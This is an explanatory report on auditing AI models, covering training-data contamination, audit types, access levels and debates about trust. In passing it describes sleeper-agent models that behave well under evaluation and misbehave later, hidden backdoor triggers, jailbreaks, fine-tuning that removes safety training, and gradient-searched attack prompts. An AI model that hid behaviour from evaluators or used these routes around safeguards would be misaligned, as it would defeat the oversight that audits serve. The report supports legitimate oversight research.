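# Auditability as a condition for trust in AI models, and how auditors get access today

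## What an audit of an AI model is

An audit of an AI model is an independent check of what the model's developer claims about it, or of how the developer works. The auditor measures these claims or practices against a stated standard, using evidence that the public does not have. The models are mostly large language models, programs that produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Their behaviour comes from their weights, the billions of numbers a model learns in training, rather than from rules that someone wrote by hand. The file of weights contains no account of what the model learned or from which material, so outsiders depend on what the developer tells them.

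Developers advertise their models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A score is informative only if the model had not seen the questions before. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international review of research on general-purpose AI, lists prior exposure to test questions, called data contamination, among the reasons why many tests give limited insight into real performance. A developer may therefore add an assurance that it did not train the model on the test questions. This report uses that assurance as an example throughout to show what an outsider would have to see to know whether such a claim is true.

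### How a model comes to be, and what each stage leaves behind

AI models are developed in stages: data collection, a first long training run, further training, assembly into a product, release and updates. These stages overlap in practice, and each leaves records. Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026) catalogued these records for criminal investigators in *FALC*, and most of those they list would be just as useful to an auditor.

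The developer first gathers an immense number of examples from across the internet, buys or generates more, and removes duplicates and harmful material. This leaves raw files, half-processed copies, the scripts that did the processing, access logs and sometimes invoices. The files are the best evidence on the example claim, because anyone who has them can search them for the questions. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a French-English model, describes such a search for two generations of OLMo, a model family with public training data. It estimates that 1% of the questions in MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions from chemistry to law, appeared word for word in the first generation's data, and 24% in the second's. Finding questions in the data does not prove that the model's score is inflated. The second-generation OLMo model did better on the questions found in its data, but so did a Llama model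 from Meta with its own training data, so those questions may simply be easier.

Pre-training comes next. The developer runs tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to adjust the model's weights to fit the data. The developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at particular moments in training, and keeps the training code, the settings, the error curves and the machines' usage logs. These records connect the data to the model. A clean folder of text is evidence about a model only if the model was trained on that folder and nothing else. (Proving the connection to a suspicious outsider is a separate research problem.) The weights alone help much less in establishing what data the model was trained on. Staeves and colleagues judge that investigators can obtain a finished model and its checkpoints with established methods, but will need new techniques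 to work out from them what content the model has memorised.

Pre-training yields a base model, and post-training refines it. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Each step has its own data and can leave its own checkpoint, so the search for test questions has to be repeated for each step. In *Apertus 1.5*, a report on a model built by Swiss public institutions, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) say they removed 179,538 of 6,113,458 fine-tuning examples (2.94%) because these matched benchmark questions. The count is only a rough measure of how many examples contained test questions, because the filter removed 17% of the examples in one multilingual source, which Xu and colleagues attribute mostly to false alarms.

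Filters also miss some test data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of Olmo 3, a later model in the OLMo family. In the reinforcement learning data, they found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles. The Olmo team had run a standard filter and reported ZebraLogic scores. It has since corrected the error. An auditor who looked only at the pre-training data would have passed the model.

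Spiesberger and colleagues then looked for reworded duplicates, training items that pose the same problem as a test question in different words and are harder to catch. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, had at least one in the data, as did 76% of a set of competition problems from the site Codeforces. These are lower bounds, since the search covered all the post-training data but only 1% of the pre-training data. None of the published filters they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. They also wrote artificial duplicates for MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, and mixed them into training at about 4 items in 10,000, the rate they had estimated for real data. This raised accuracy on other MuSR questions by 10 to 11 percentage points, though the size of the effect varied across benchmarks.

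So a developer's statement that "we did not train on the test questions" can be read literally or more loosely. The literal claim could be true while the looser one, which is what a buyer cares about, is false. An auditor has to settle which claim to examine before opening any files.

After training, the developer builds the model into a product with filters, a chat window, web access and other tools. This produces ordinary source code and, once people use the product, logs of what it did. The example claim can become irrelevant at this stage, because a product with web access might look up the answers during the test, which would raise its score without any training on them. Release adds packaged copies of the model, which an auditor can compare before and after transfer to check for tampering. Developers often continue to fine-tune a model after release, each time with new data, so a finding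 about one version does not carry over to the next. Version histories and backups, if kept, record what changed and when.

### Audit, evaluation, red-teaming, certification, self-assessment

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a detailed proposal for audits of the leading developers, defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. The audit is meant to give assurance that the organisation's statements are accurate, that it meets the standards that apply to it, or both. Under the proposal, auditors of frontier companies, whose models are at most a year behind the best, must also be third parties and have deep, secure access to non-public information. To check the example claim under those conditions, someone outside the company would search the actual training files and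 run records, using an agreed definition of a match.

An evaluation, in the usual sense, tests what a model can do or tends to do. Brundage and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any measurement of a system or the organisation behind it. Rerunning the benchmark is an evaluation. It produces a score, but a model can score highly either because it reasons well or because it was trained on the answers.

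In red-teaming, people attack a model to find out how it fails, for instance by persuading it to help with a crime. A red team could try to make the model recite the test questions from memory. Success would be strong evidence against the claim, but failure would show little, because a model can benefit from material that it never repeats.

Certification is a formal decision that something meets a standard, usually with a label or document that others can rely on. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, member states designate independent organisations, called "notified bodies", to assess whether certain high-risk systems meet the Act's requirements. A certificate records the outcome of an examination, and its worth depends on how good that examination was.

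Self-assessment is the developer's check of its own work, such as the Apertus team's count of removed examples. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) note in *Can AI be Auditable?* that outsiders do not regard internal audits as independent and that companies rarely share the results. The Apertus count is unusual because the team also published its data, so anyone who doubts the count can repeat the search without asking anyone.

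### Auditability, transparency and explainability

Whether an audit can succeed depends largely on what the developer did beforehand. A model is auditable when there is evidence that an independent party can use to check claims about it. Verma and colleagues count documentation, traceable data and access to logs among the conditions for auditability, and they distinguish it from two ideas that people often confuse with it.

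Transparency concerns the information that a developer makes available about a system, above all what it publishes. Explainability concerns whether people can understand why a system gave a particular output. In the benchmark example, a developer that publishes a ten-page description of its training data is being transparent, but if it has deleted the data, nobody can check the description. A researcher who can explain why the model chose answer B on question 12 may still not know whether that question was in the training files. Another developer might publish nothing but keep every file and log and open them to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement. Its model would be auditable even though the developer is not transparent. Brundage and colleagues want roughly this last arrangement because they hold that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential and take expertise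 to interpret.

Record-keeping is the weak point. Verma and colleagues report that AI developers often work on several projects at once in a fast-moving industry and tend to treat documentation as time-consuming and optional. An auditor who arrives two years later cannot make up for missing logs.

### Model, product and company

An audit can examine a model, a product or a company's practices. The model is the trained set of weights. The product is the model together with everything built around it. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. The company's practices include who decides what goes into training, who guards the weights and what happens when an employee reports a problem.

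Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors", or drawing a conclusion about the whole from examining one part. They argue that an audit of a frontier developer should cover the whole organisation, because even a model that the company only uses internally can cause harm.

The example gives them modest support. It sounds like a claim about a model, but it is a negative claim, and searching the files that the developer hands over can show only that those files are clean. There could be other files, or someone could have run an extra week of fine-tuning before the launch on data that never reached the central store. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem and treat it as the core difficulty of audits at high levels of assurance. The relevant evidence lies with the company: training-run records, interviews with staff, and accounts of computing time that an auditor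 can compare with what the company declared. A claim about the product needs its own check, for example of whether the search tool was switched off during the test.

### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

How much of this an outsider can do without the developer's help depends on what the developer has released.

| Kind of model | What outsiders get | Examples | What they can do about the example claim |
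|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | An app or a programming interface to which they can send queries | The models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT; Anthropic's Claude | Ask questions and look for signs of recall |
| Open-weight | The weights, usually without the training data | Alibaba's Qwen3.5; Google's Gemma 4 | Also study the weights and retrain the model, but with no data to search |
| Fully open | Weights, training data and training code | Apertus 1.5; Instella-MoE; Olmo 3 | Search the data and retrace the training stages |

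People often use "open source" for both of the last two rows. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), a guide for researchers, uses the term "open-washing" for claiming the reputation or legal benefits of openness without releasing what would make a model fully open. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pre-training, covers 41 releases whose weights anyone can download. Only 14 of them came with substantial access to training code and data, or with enough information for others to reproduce the work, while the other 27 offered little beyond the weights.

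Fully open releases can be very thorough. According to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), the developers of Instella-MoE, a model trained on AMD chips, published checkpoints from every major training stage, along with data mixtures and code. The Apertus team did much the same. But Xu and colleagues concede that fully open models still trail open-weight ones in ability, and that the most capable models are closed. So the models outsiders can examine most easily are not the ones they have most reason to worry about. This is one reason *Frontier AI Auditing* confines its proposal to closed models, which outsiders cannot examine unless the developer gives them access.

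### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is reliance on someone whose conduct one cannot fully check, and trustworthiness is deserving that reliance. A buyer who accepts a closed developer's assurance that the test questions were not in the training data is trusting the developer. An engineer who has searched the complete training data and retraced the training run does not need to trust the developer on this point.

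Buyers may trust a careless company with a good name and doubt a careful one they have never heard of. Brundage and colleagues call trust "well-calibrated" when the public's confidence rises and falls with what developers deserve. Honesty alone does not make a developer trustworthy. Half of a test set ended up in Olmo's training data even though the team hid nothing and ran its filter.

Even when a model is fully open, its users still rely on others. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight high-end processors to convert 260 gigabytes of Olmo's training text into a form they could search by meaning, and then had to judge which matches were real. Most users will never repeat that work, but they can read the result and decide whether to trust the people who did it.

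## The argument that trust will require auditability

People who predict that AI models will have to be auditable before the world trusts them mean different things by "auditable." Some mean that an independent party must check developers' claims. Others mean that developers must be able to prove how they trained a model. Still others want developers to publish the weights and training records so that anyone can check. It helps to separate these demands because a good argument for independent checks can be a poor one for publication.

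### Three strengths of the claim

Brundage and colleagues make the mildest version of this argument. They argue that broad and lasting adoption of AI needs "credible scrutiny by independent experts", but they do not ask developers to publish weights or data. They envision something like financial auditing, in which auditors read confidential accounts and publish a conclusion. They grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest level, auditors typically spend a few weeks on one system and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out serious, deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers generally and the next one up as a near-term goal for the leading developers. If a developer claimed that it did not train on the test questions, an auditor at the lowest level would typically get a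 company statement about the training process, while an auditor one level up would also see part of the training data.

In a stronger version of the argument, outside checks count for little unless the developer can prove how it made the model. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) argues this for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI safety, and Mithril Security, a start-up that works on secure hardware. It points out that even the documents a law may require leave readers trusting the developer's account, because nobody could tell if the developer handed over a false or partial training set. The paper proposes an "AI bill of materials", a document that lists what went into a model and is cryptographically linked to its weights, so that any later change to the weights would show. Auditors could then establish which data, code and computing power produced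 the model, and users could confirm which model they were using.

The strongest version of the argument also requires developers to publish their models and training materials. Huynh and Hardouin's *Open Source Is Crucial for AI Transparency but Needs More Tooling*, also from Mithril Security, calls open source necessary but not sufficient for tracing where a model came from. Two training runs with the same data and code usually produce slightly different weights, so a sceptic cannot confirm the developer's account by repeating the training. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) reports removing this obstacle for a small model with 1.61 billion weights. Their company, Gensyn, published the weights, the pre-training data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 training steps. Anyone can replay a step on ordinary hardware and compare the result bit by bit. The paper calls such a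 model "fully auditable" and ranks it above open source. Part of the paper's case is an objection to a few companies deciding who gets access to AI.

Huynh and Hardouin qualify their own claim that openness is necessary for trust. They accept that a regulator could inspect confidential data and code, use tracing tools and sign a report, and that this would give people some trust. They prefer openness because users of a closed service could not tell whether it ran the inspected model, and because they trust a whole community's scrutiny more than one auditor's. Those are reasons to think publication is better, but they don't show that trust is impossible without it. Mithril Security and Gensyn build the tools they say the world will need, so their forecasts call for some caution.

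Each version addresses a different suspicion. Having an outside auditor search the training files addresses the suspicion that the developer lied about what is in them. Proof of how the developer trained the model addresses the suspicion that the developer also used other files. Publication addresses the suspicion that the auditor was careless or had a stake in the result.

### The premises

All three versions draw on roughly the same argument, which has five premises:

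1. The stakes of relying on AI models are rising.
2. The developer knows more about its model than anyone else and has reasons to shade what it says.
3. Tests of a model's behaviour do not settle whether it deserves trust.
4. Checking from the inside is affordable, or will be.
5. Those with the power to refuse a model will demand such checks.

If premises 1 to 4 are true, it would be unwise to trust an unaudited model. But people might do so anyway, so the prediction that trust *will* require audits depends on premise 5.

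Brundage and colleagues point out that AI systems already inform decisions affecting billions of people and increasingly act on their own. They add that many experts expect the best systems to exceed human performance across most tasks in the coming years. A fault in a leading model can also reach every product that other companies build on it. More severe incidents would support the premise that the stakes are rising, as would wider use of AI in work where mistakes do serious harm and are hard to reverse. The premise would fail if progress stalled, or if people used models only for jobs where errors do little harm and are easy to spot, such as drafting a letter that someone reads before sending. Rising stakes do not always favour audits, because a hospital that stands to gain a great deal from a model also loses more by waiting for an audit.

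Developers can have reasons to shade the truth without acting in bad faith. Brundage and colleagues describe companies that compete on speed and capability while also deciding whether their own models are safe to release. Safety staff at these companies can come under pressure to narrow the tests or sign off early. Aguirre and Millet add that competition and the experimental nature of the work give even honest teams reasons to under-report how much training a model took and how many unplanned changes went into it. One could test the premise by comparing developers' statements with their records, obtained through leaks, court disclosure or audits. If the statements were consistently accurate, including the unflattering ones, the premise would be much weaker. But the companies hold nearly all of that evidence, so the test would itself require something like an audit.

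The premise about testing rests on the possibility that a developer could build a model to pass the tests. Aguirre and Millet cite an experiment in which researchers at Anthropic trained a "sleeper agent", a model that behaved well under evaluation and misbehaved later. Blind trials could provide evidence for or against the premise. One team would plant a hidden behaviour in a model, and another would try to find it using only queries. If the second team usually succeeded, the case for looking inside models would be much weaker.

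Even if tests usually fail, it does not follow that a proven training history is enough. Huynh and Hardouin reason that clean data and clean code should produce a well-behaved model, but they set aside "alignment issues", in which a model's behaviour departs from what its developer intended. These issues are among the main reasons people worry about advanced AI. A developer could prove every step of an honest training run and still have made a model that misbehaves in ways nobody planned, so proof of training has to be used alongside tests.

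How practical the checks are depends on which version of the claim is meant. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that audits at the lowest level were already possible, that the next level could follow by mid-2026 with investment in protecting trade secrets, and that the two highest levels were not yet feasible. Aguirre and Millet's tool covered only fine-tuning, and no third party had audited it. A leading developer could settle much of this by training a full-size model in a verifiable way, at modest extra cost and without exposing its methods. Few developers would voluntarily accept checks that made training several times slower or gave away what they sell.

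Publishing a model's weights also creates a risk that better tools cannot reduce. Brundage and colleagues note that someone who steals a model's weights can run them without the company's safeguards. Anyone who downloads published weights can do the same, so publishing the weights of a dangerous model, the strongest form of auditability, could make the danger worse.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that demand for audits could come from governments, business customers, investors and insurers. Some insurers already exclude harm from AI, and audits would give them the information they need to offer cover, with better terms for businesses that use audited models. A buyer could also point to an audit if a court later asked whether it had taken reasonable care. Without audits, careless developers can make the same safety claims as careful ones while spending less on safety work. There are some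 signs of interest in the stronger version too. Aguirre and Millet mention that the United States Army asked industry for information about an AI bill of materials in November 2023, though such a request falls far short of making one a condition of purchase.

In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, one of her BBC Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) observes that people often tell pollsters they distrust an institution and then go on relying on it. She argues that what people do is better evidence of trust than what they say when they have alternatives, but shows little either way when they have none. By this standard, an office worker's use of the only chatbot the employer provides is not evidence of whether they trust it. A buyer who turned down a better or cheaper model because nobody had audited it would be good evidence for premise 5, and buyers with a free choice who kept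 picking unaudited models would be good evidence against it.

Brundage and colleagues do not seem to expect the demand to arise by itself. They ask governments to include audits in their purchasing rules, and they count stronger incentives among the most urgent needs. They observe that many industries introduced rigorous outside oversight only after serious incidents. The United States began requiring medicines to be approved before sale after a drug called sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. Premise 5 may likewise come true after harm that audits should have prevented.

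### Rival states

The argument takes a different form between governments. Brundage and colleagues describe a race in which countries lack verified information about each other's AI and feel pressure to cut corners on safety. An agreement on common safety rules could benefit them all, but a country that complies while a rival cheats may end up worse off than with no agreement. Since neither can rely on the other's promise, each would want to verify compliance, as parties to arms control agreements do through inspections.

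Two of the premises are easy to defend here, since rival governments have obvious motives to mislead each other and each can refuse to sign. The premise that verification is practical is harder to defend. Brundage and colleagues say such agreements would call for "treaty-grade" verification, whose conclusions hold even if the audited side takes every opportunity to deceive. This is their highest assurance level and one of two they consider out of reach for now. Suppose two countries agreed not to train any model with more than a certain amount of computing power. Inspectors would face the completeness problem across whole countries, because a clean report on the declared data centres would not rule out a forbidden training run elsewhere.

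It is also unclear who the inspectors would be. Brundage and colleagues think competing governments are unlikely to give each other deep access, although they note that states have inspected each other's missile facilities. They suggest independent auditors as intermediaries, but both governments would then have to trust the same organisation with some of their most sensitive technology. They also mention research into chip features that could confirm that a training run stayed below a limit without revealing anything else about it, which would require less trust in any organisation.

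Governments can also sign agreements that nobody verifies, so the argument applies only to agreements under which each side would gain by cheating undetected. That probably includes any serious limit on AI development. Verifying these agreements would also do little to build trust in the models, because a country that confirmed its rival had stayed under a computing limit would still know very little about whether the rival's models were safe to use.

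### O'Neill on disclosure and trust

O'Neill's lectures also challenge the idea that more checking brings more trust. She was speaking about British public life, above all schools, hospitals and universities, which had faced two decades of growing demands for targets, league tables and public reports while complaints of mistrust multiplied. O'Neill argues that deception rather than secrecy damages trust, and that openness does little to prevent deception. People who know that everything they write will become public may massage the truth or write something bland, and readers receive more information than they can sort. Twenty years later, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen credited O'Neill, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, with showing that trust and transparency, which most people think go together, are in tension.

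This is a serious objection to the case for publishing everything. Very few people can make sense of a large model's training text, and a company that expects outsiders to scrutinize its internal test reports may start writing blander ones. A confidential audit largely avoids both problems. It resembles O'Neill's remedy, "intelligent accountability", in which institutions explain their successes and failures to people who have the time and experience to assess the evidence and who judge it independently. O'Neill also wants people to be able to trace claims to particular sources and check them. A bill of materials that ties a set of weights to a set of files is at least an attempt at such tracing.

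Her evidence that accountability had failed is open to question by her own reasoning. She treats the rise in reported mistrust as a sign that the new controls were not working, but she argues in the same lectures that such reports are poor evidence of what people actually trust, and that the supposed crisis may be mostly a "culture of suspicion".

O'Neill argues that guarantees are always incomplete and that people need trust for whatever the guarantees don't cover: "Where we have guarantees or proofs, we don't need to trust." On this view, hoping to create trust through proof is confused, because proof doesn't help people with anything outside its scope. Auditors don't solve the problem, because someone would have to check them too, and O'Neill thinks the question of who guards the guardians has no complete answer.

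The best reply to the objection that audits also require trust is that they can require less of it, and can shift it from the developer to an auditor who is easier to check. Without an audit, a buyer has to take the developer's word on many points that the buyer cannot check, even though the developer profits from the sale. After an audit, the buyer mainly has to trust that the auditor is competent and honest. This requires less faith if the auditor gains nothing from a favourable result. It is also easier to check, because an auditor who examines several developers builds up a record, and thousands of buyers can share the work of scrutinising it.

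The condition about the auditor's interests is demanding. If the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire a different one next year, the buyer is still indirectly trusting the developer. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient firm, and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. They also call for other ways of paying auditors. Even with an ideal auditor, the buyer still has to trust the developer to some extent, because companies keep changing their products and a finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

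### Power on audit as ritual

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, raised doubts about audits themselves. His book *The Audit Society* describes the rapid growth of auditing in Britain and North America since the early 1980s, as it spread from company accounts to medicine, the environment and teaching. The subtitle, *Rituals of Verification*, reflects the worry that audits can reassure people without verifying very much. Verma and colleagues quote Power's description of an audit as "an active process of making things auditable". An organisation that expects auditors has reason to produce records they can check, and those records can stop matching the work they are supposed to describe. Verma and colleagues also quote an earlier scholar, Pentland, who wrote that auditing turns something untrustworthy into a form that auditors and the public "can be comfortable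 with". People can feel this comfort even if the thing being audited has not become more trustworthy.

O'Neill gives examples of the drift. If one examination board sets easier papers, schools have a reason to choose it, even if its syllabus is worse. If hospitals can shorten waiting lists faster by concentrating on certain procedures, they have a reason to do so, whatever the medical priorities. In AI, an auditor who only checked that the Olmo team had run a standard filter would have missed the test questions in Olmo 3's training data.

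Writing in The Independent when his pamphlet *The Audit Explosion* came out, Power accepted that audits, "and often very demanding ones", are needed, because business and the public sector tend towards fraud and waste without strict outside oversight. But he objected that Britain had taken a narrow idea of audit too far and let it displace other kinds of accountability. *There is no such thing as an audit society* criticises his thesis and attributes the popularity of his terms partly to how much he published and largely to his admirers. The popularity of those terms does not show that most audits are empty.

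People can test whether a particular audit is a ritual by planting a known fault to see whether the auditor catches it, asking a second auditor to repeat the work, or counting how often audits produce findings that hurt the company. Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards against box-ticking. Auditors would set their own measures instead of confirming the company's, and findings would lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer held. A separate body would hold auditors to account and could revoke their accreditation. Brundage and colleagues model this body on the board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. That precedent is only partly encouraging, because they also report that financial auditing has continued to struggle with conflicts of interest and a focus on procedure since the reform.

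Cryptographic checks offer another way to answer Power. They rely on hashes, short fingerprints of a file that change if any part of the file changes. An auditor who wants to please the client cannot alter whether two hashes match. With Open-1B, a suspicious outsider can rerun a training step instead of reading someone's opinion of it. But Huynh and Hardouin acknowledge that tracing tools only tie the weights to the data and code, so someone still has to examine the data to find anything malicious in it. If nobody does, a "verified" label on the model would offer the kind of comfort that worried Power.

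## Levels of access and what each lets an auditor find

Whether an audit is meaningful depends largely on what the developer lets the auditor see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that sending questions to a model and reading its answers is not enough. As far as outsiders knew at the time, voluntary audits of the leading closed models had involved little more than that. Casper and colleagues feared that this practice would become a rule, and some companies had an interest in that outcome. When Google lobbied the European Union over its draft AI Act in 2021, it claimed, without giving evidence, that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as checking inputs against outputs.

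Casper and colleagues borrow the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box access from software testing, and add "outside-the-box" access for everything that surrounds the model.

### Black-box access

With black-box access, an auditor can send the model any input and read the output. This is enough to run a benchmark, compare the answers that different groups of people get, or look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model ignore its safety training.

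A developer can make this kind of access far more informative than a customer's account. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways to do this. The developer might give the auditor training checkpoints, or a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse harmful requests. The developer might also show the raw chain of thought, which is the unedited reasoning a model writes before its answer, and let the auditor switch off the filters that screen inputs and outputs. When the public version declines to explain how to grow a pathogen, an auditor cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or only refuses to share it, but can find out by asking the helpful-only version.

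Checkpoints could help an auditor check a developer's claim that it did not train on the test questions. If the benchmark score jumps between two checkpoints while the score on new questions of the same difficulty stays flat, the auditor has reason to ask what data the developer used between them.

An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of a model's possible inputs. Casper and colleagues point out that a black-box test can prove that a fault exists, by producing it, but that no finite number of queries can prove its absence without further assumptions. The clearest case is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only on a particular trigger. An auditor who never enters the trigger sees nothing wrong. A developer who learns the test questions in advance can also correct the model's answers to them and leave the underlying fault in place. Asking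 the model to explain itself helps little, because the reasons language models give often do not match how they reached their answers.

Query access poses the least risk to developers, but it still poses some. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) rate the risks of each type of access for a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. They rate the risk that queries will expose ways around a model's safeguards as high. They rate the risk of theft as medium, because someone who collects enough of a model's answers can train an imitation on them, a practice called distillation.

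### Grey-box access

Grey-box access adds some information from inside the model, often the probability it assigns to each possible next piece of text. It can also include some activations, the numbers that pass between the model's internal parts as it processes an input.

If a model gives a dangerous answer about once in a thousand attempts, an auditor who sees only the text needs thousands of attempts to measure that rate, but one who sees the model's output probabilities can estimate it from far fewer. The auditor could also check whether the model assigns a much higher probability to the exact wording of a benchmark question than to a paraphrase, which would suggest that the question was in the training data. This check could still miss reworded duplicates, like those Spiesberger and colleagues found in Olmo 3's data.

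An auditor may also get to fine-tune the model. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but a model often remains able to comply with them. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which further training on a small number of harmful examples undid nearly all of a model's safety training. An auditor who fine-tunes a model this way learns what someone who stole it, or a customer with fine-tuning rights, could get out of it.

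The developer faces a new risk of reverse engineering. Charnock and colleagues explain that outsiders can use output probabilities to work out details of a model's size and architecture that the company treats as secret. Criminals could also use a leaked record of which fine-tuning data broke the safeguards.

### White-box access

White-box access lets an auditor examine the model's weights, its architecture and all its activations. The auditor can also compute gradients, which measure how much an output would change if a number in the model or its input changed slightly.

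With access to gradients, an auditor can search for failures by calculation rather than guesswork. The auditor picks a forbidden answer, computes which changes to the prompt would make it more likely, tries the most promising ones and repeats. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish that a human tester would be very unlikely to think of. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, both closed models, came from researchers who used this method on an open-weight model and found that the resulting prompts also worked on the closed ones.

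An auditor can also alter the model's activations directly instead of changing the prompt. This might expose a backdoor whose trigger is almost impossible to guess, because the internal state the trigger produces may be easier to find. Casper and colleagues describe this as an active area of research, and much of their evidence that it works comes from image models.

White-box access also lets auditors try to read what a model represents internally. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may pander to its users' politics. To show that it doesn't, an auditor with only black-box access can do no more than collect conversations in which it didn't pander. With white-box access, the auditor can also train a small program, called a probe, to predict from the model's activations whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal. If no probe could do this, that would be stronger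 evidence that the chatbot doesn't adjust its answers to the user's politics. In practice, a capable chatbot probably does represent what users say about themselves, and the auditor would then have to find out whether this affects its answers, which is harder.

Developers mainly fear that the weights will leak. Hurel and colleagues cite Meta's LLaMA: in February 2023 Meta sent the model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, was leaked on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. They consider permission to change the weights riskier than permission to read them, because someone who can change a model can plant a backdoor or remove its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on a closed model.

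### Outside-the-box access

Outside-the-box access covers the training data, code, documentation, internal test results and conversations with staff. It is separate from the other three kinds rather than a step beyond them, since an auditor could have all of a model's weights without any records of how the developer made it.

Only this kind of access lets an auditor check the example claim directly, by searching the training files. Such searches also uncover problems nobody was looking for. Casper and colleagues cite researchers who searched widely used public datasets and found hateful material and child-abuse content that others had overlooked. Internal test results show an auditor which risks the company has already examined and whether it published only the favorable results. Access to the developer's code also saves time, because finding the right settings for fine-tuning a large model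 can take weeks or months.

Charnock and colleagues distinguish three degrees of training data disclosure. At the minimal degree, the auditor gets a list of the topics and websites that the developer excluded. At the substantial degree, the auditor also learns what share of the data could help with something dangerous. Only the comprehensive degree includes supervised queries of the data itself, which an auditor would need to look for the test questions.

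Hurel and colleagues rate access to training data as high-risk because it can reveal the methods behind a model, which a rival could use to build a similar one without stealing the weights. Details of the safety filters are also sensitive, because anyone who knows the threshold at which a filter blocks a request can try to stay just under it.

### Grading the access and grading the finding

Charnock and colleagues combine these kinds of access into three levels, AL1 to AL3, which grade what the developer shows the auditor.

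AL1 gives the auditor black-box access, including to the helpful-only version and the raw chain of thought, with basic information and at least 20 working days. AL2 adds output probabilities, fine-tuning and a detailed account of how the company ran its own tests. AL3 adds white-box access, full internal test reports and more time. Their designers suggest AL1 for a minor update, AL2 for a model that is significantly more capable than the last, and AL3 where the decision to release depends on the result. They created the levels partly to clarify what "appropriate" means in the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, and judged in January 2026 that leading companies could already offer AL2.

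The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose grade how confident an auditor can be in a finding, rather than how much access the auditor has. That confidence depends on access, but also on time, independence and the authority to follow up on anything suspicious. An auditor who had a model's weights for three days would have very deep access but could still conclude very little. A high level also does not mean that a company's safeguards are good, since an auditor could be highly confident that they are poor.

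| Level | Typical basis | What the auditor could catch | What the auditor could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Black-box access for weeks or a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in the documents | Undisclosed training runs; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Grey-box access, internal records and interviews, for months | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
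| AAL-3 | White-box access and the right to examine anything, for years | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks by several independent teams, including of the hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Evasion techniques that nobody has yet thought of | Several million dollars a year |

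Brundage and colleagues call the cost figures very uncertain. For the example claim, AAL-3 is the first level that gives the auditor all the training data, along with accounts of computing time that could expose a large undeclared run. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count that against the company, as financial auditors do.

People who use these scales do not always draw the lines in the same place. Hurel and colleagues adopt AL1 to AL3 from Charnock and colleagues but move the raw chain of thought up to AL2. Charnock and colleagues treat logits, the raw scores behind the output probabilities, as grey-box information, while Brundage and colleagues include them at their lowest level. Casper and colleagues say fine-tuning needs white-box or nearly white-box access, but Charnock and colleagues call it grey-box unless the auditor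 also redesigns the training objective. A reader told only that an audit took place "at AL1" therefore may not know exactly what the auditor saw. An itemised list of the auditor's access would be more useful, and Casper and colleagues want auditors to disclose both their access and their methods.

### Does more access always help?

Both scales assume that an auditor who sees more will generally find more. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested this with simulated auditors in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* Each auditor was a probe, a small neural network trained on cases with known answers and then scored on new cases. The researchers varied how much of the model the probe could access, how many queries or transcripts it had to work with, and how large it was, which stood for computing power. The probes with the least access received only the model's answer. Others also received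 the numerical scores behind the answer, and then the model's hidden layers, the stages of processing between input and output, added one at a time from the output end. The researchers ran every combination 64 times with different random choices.

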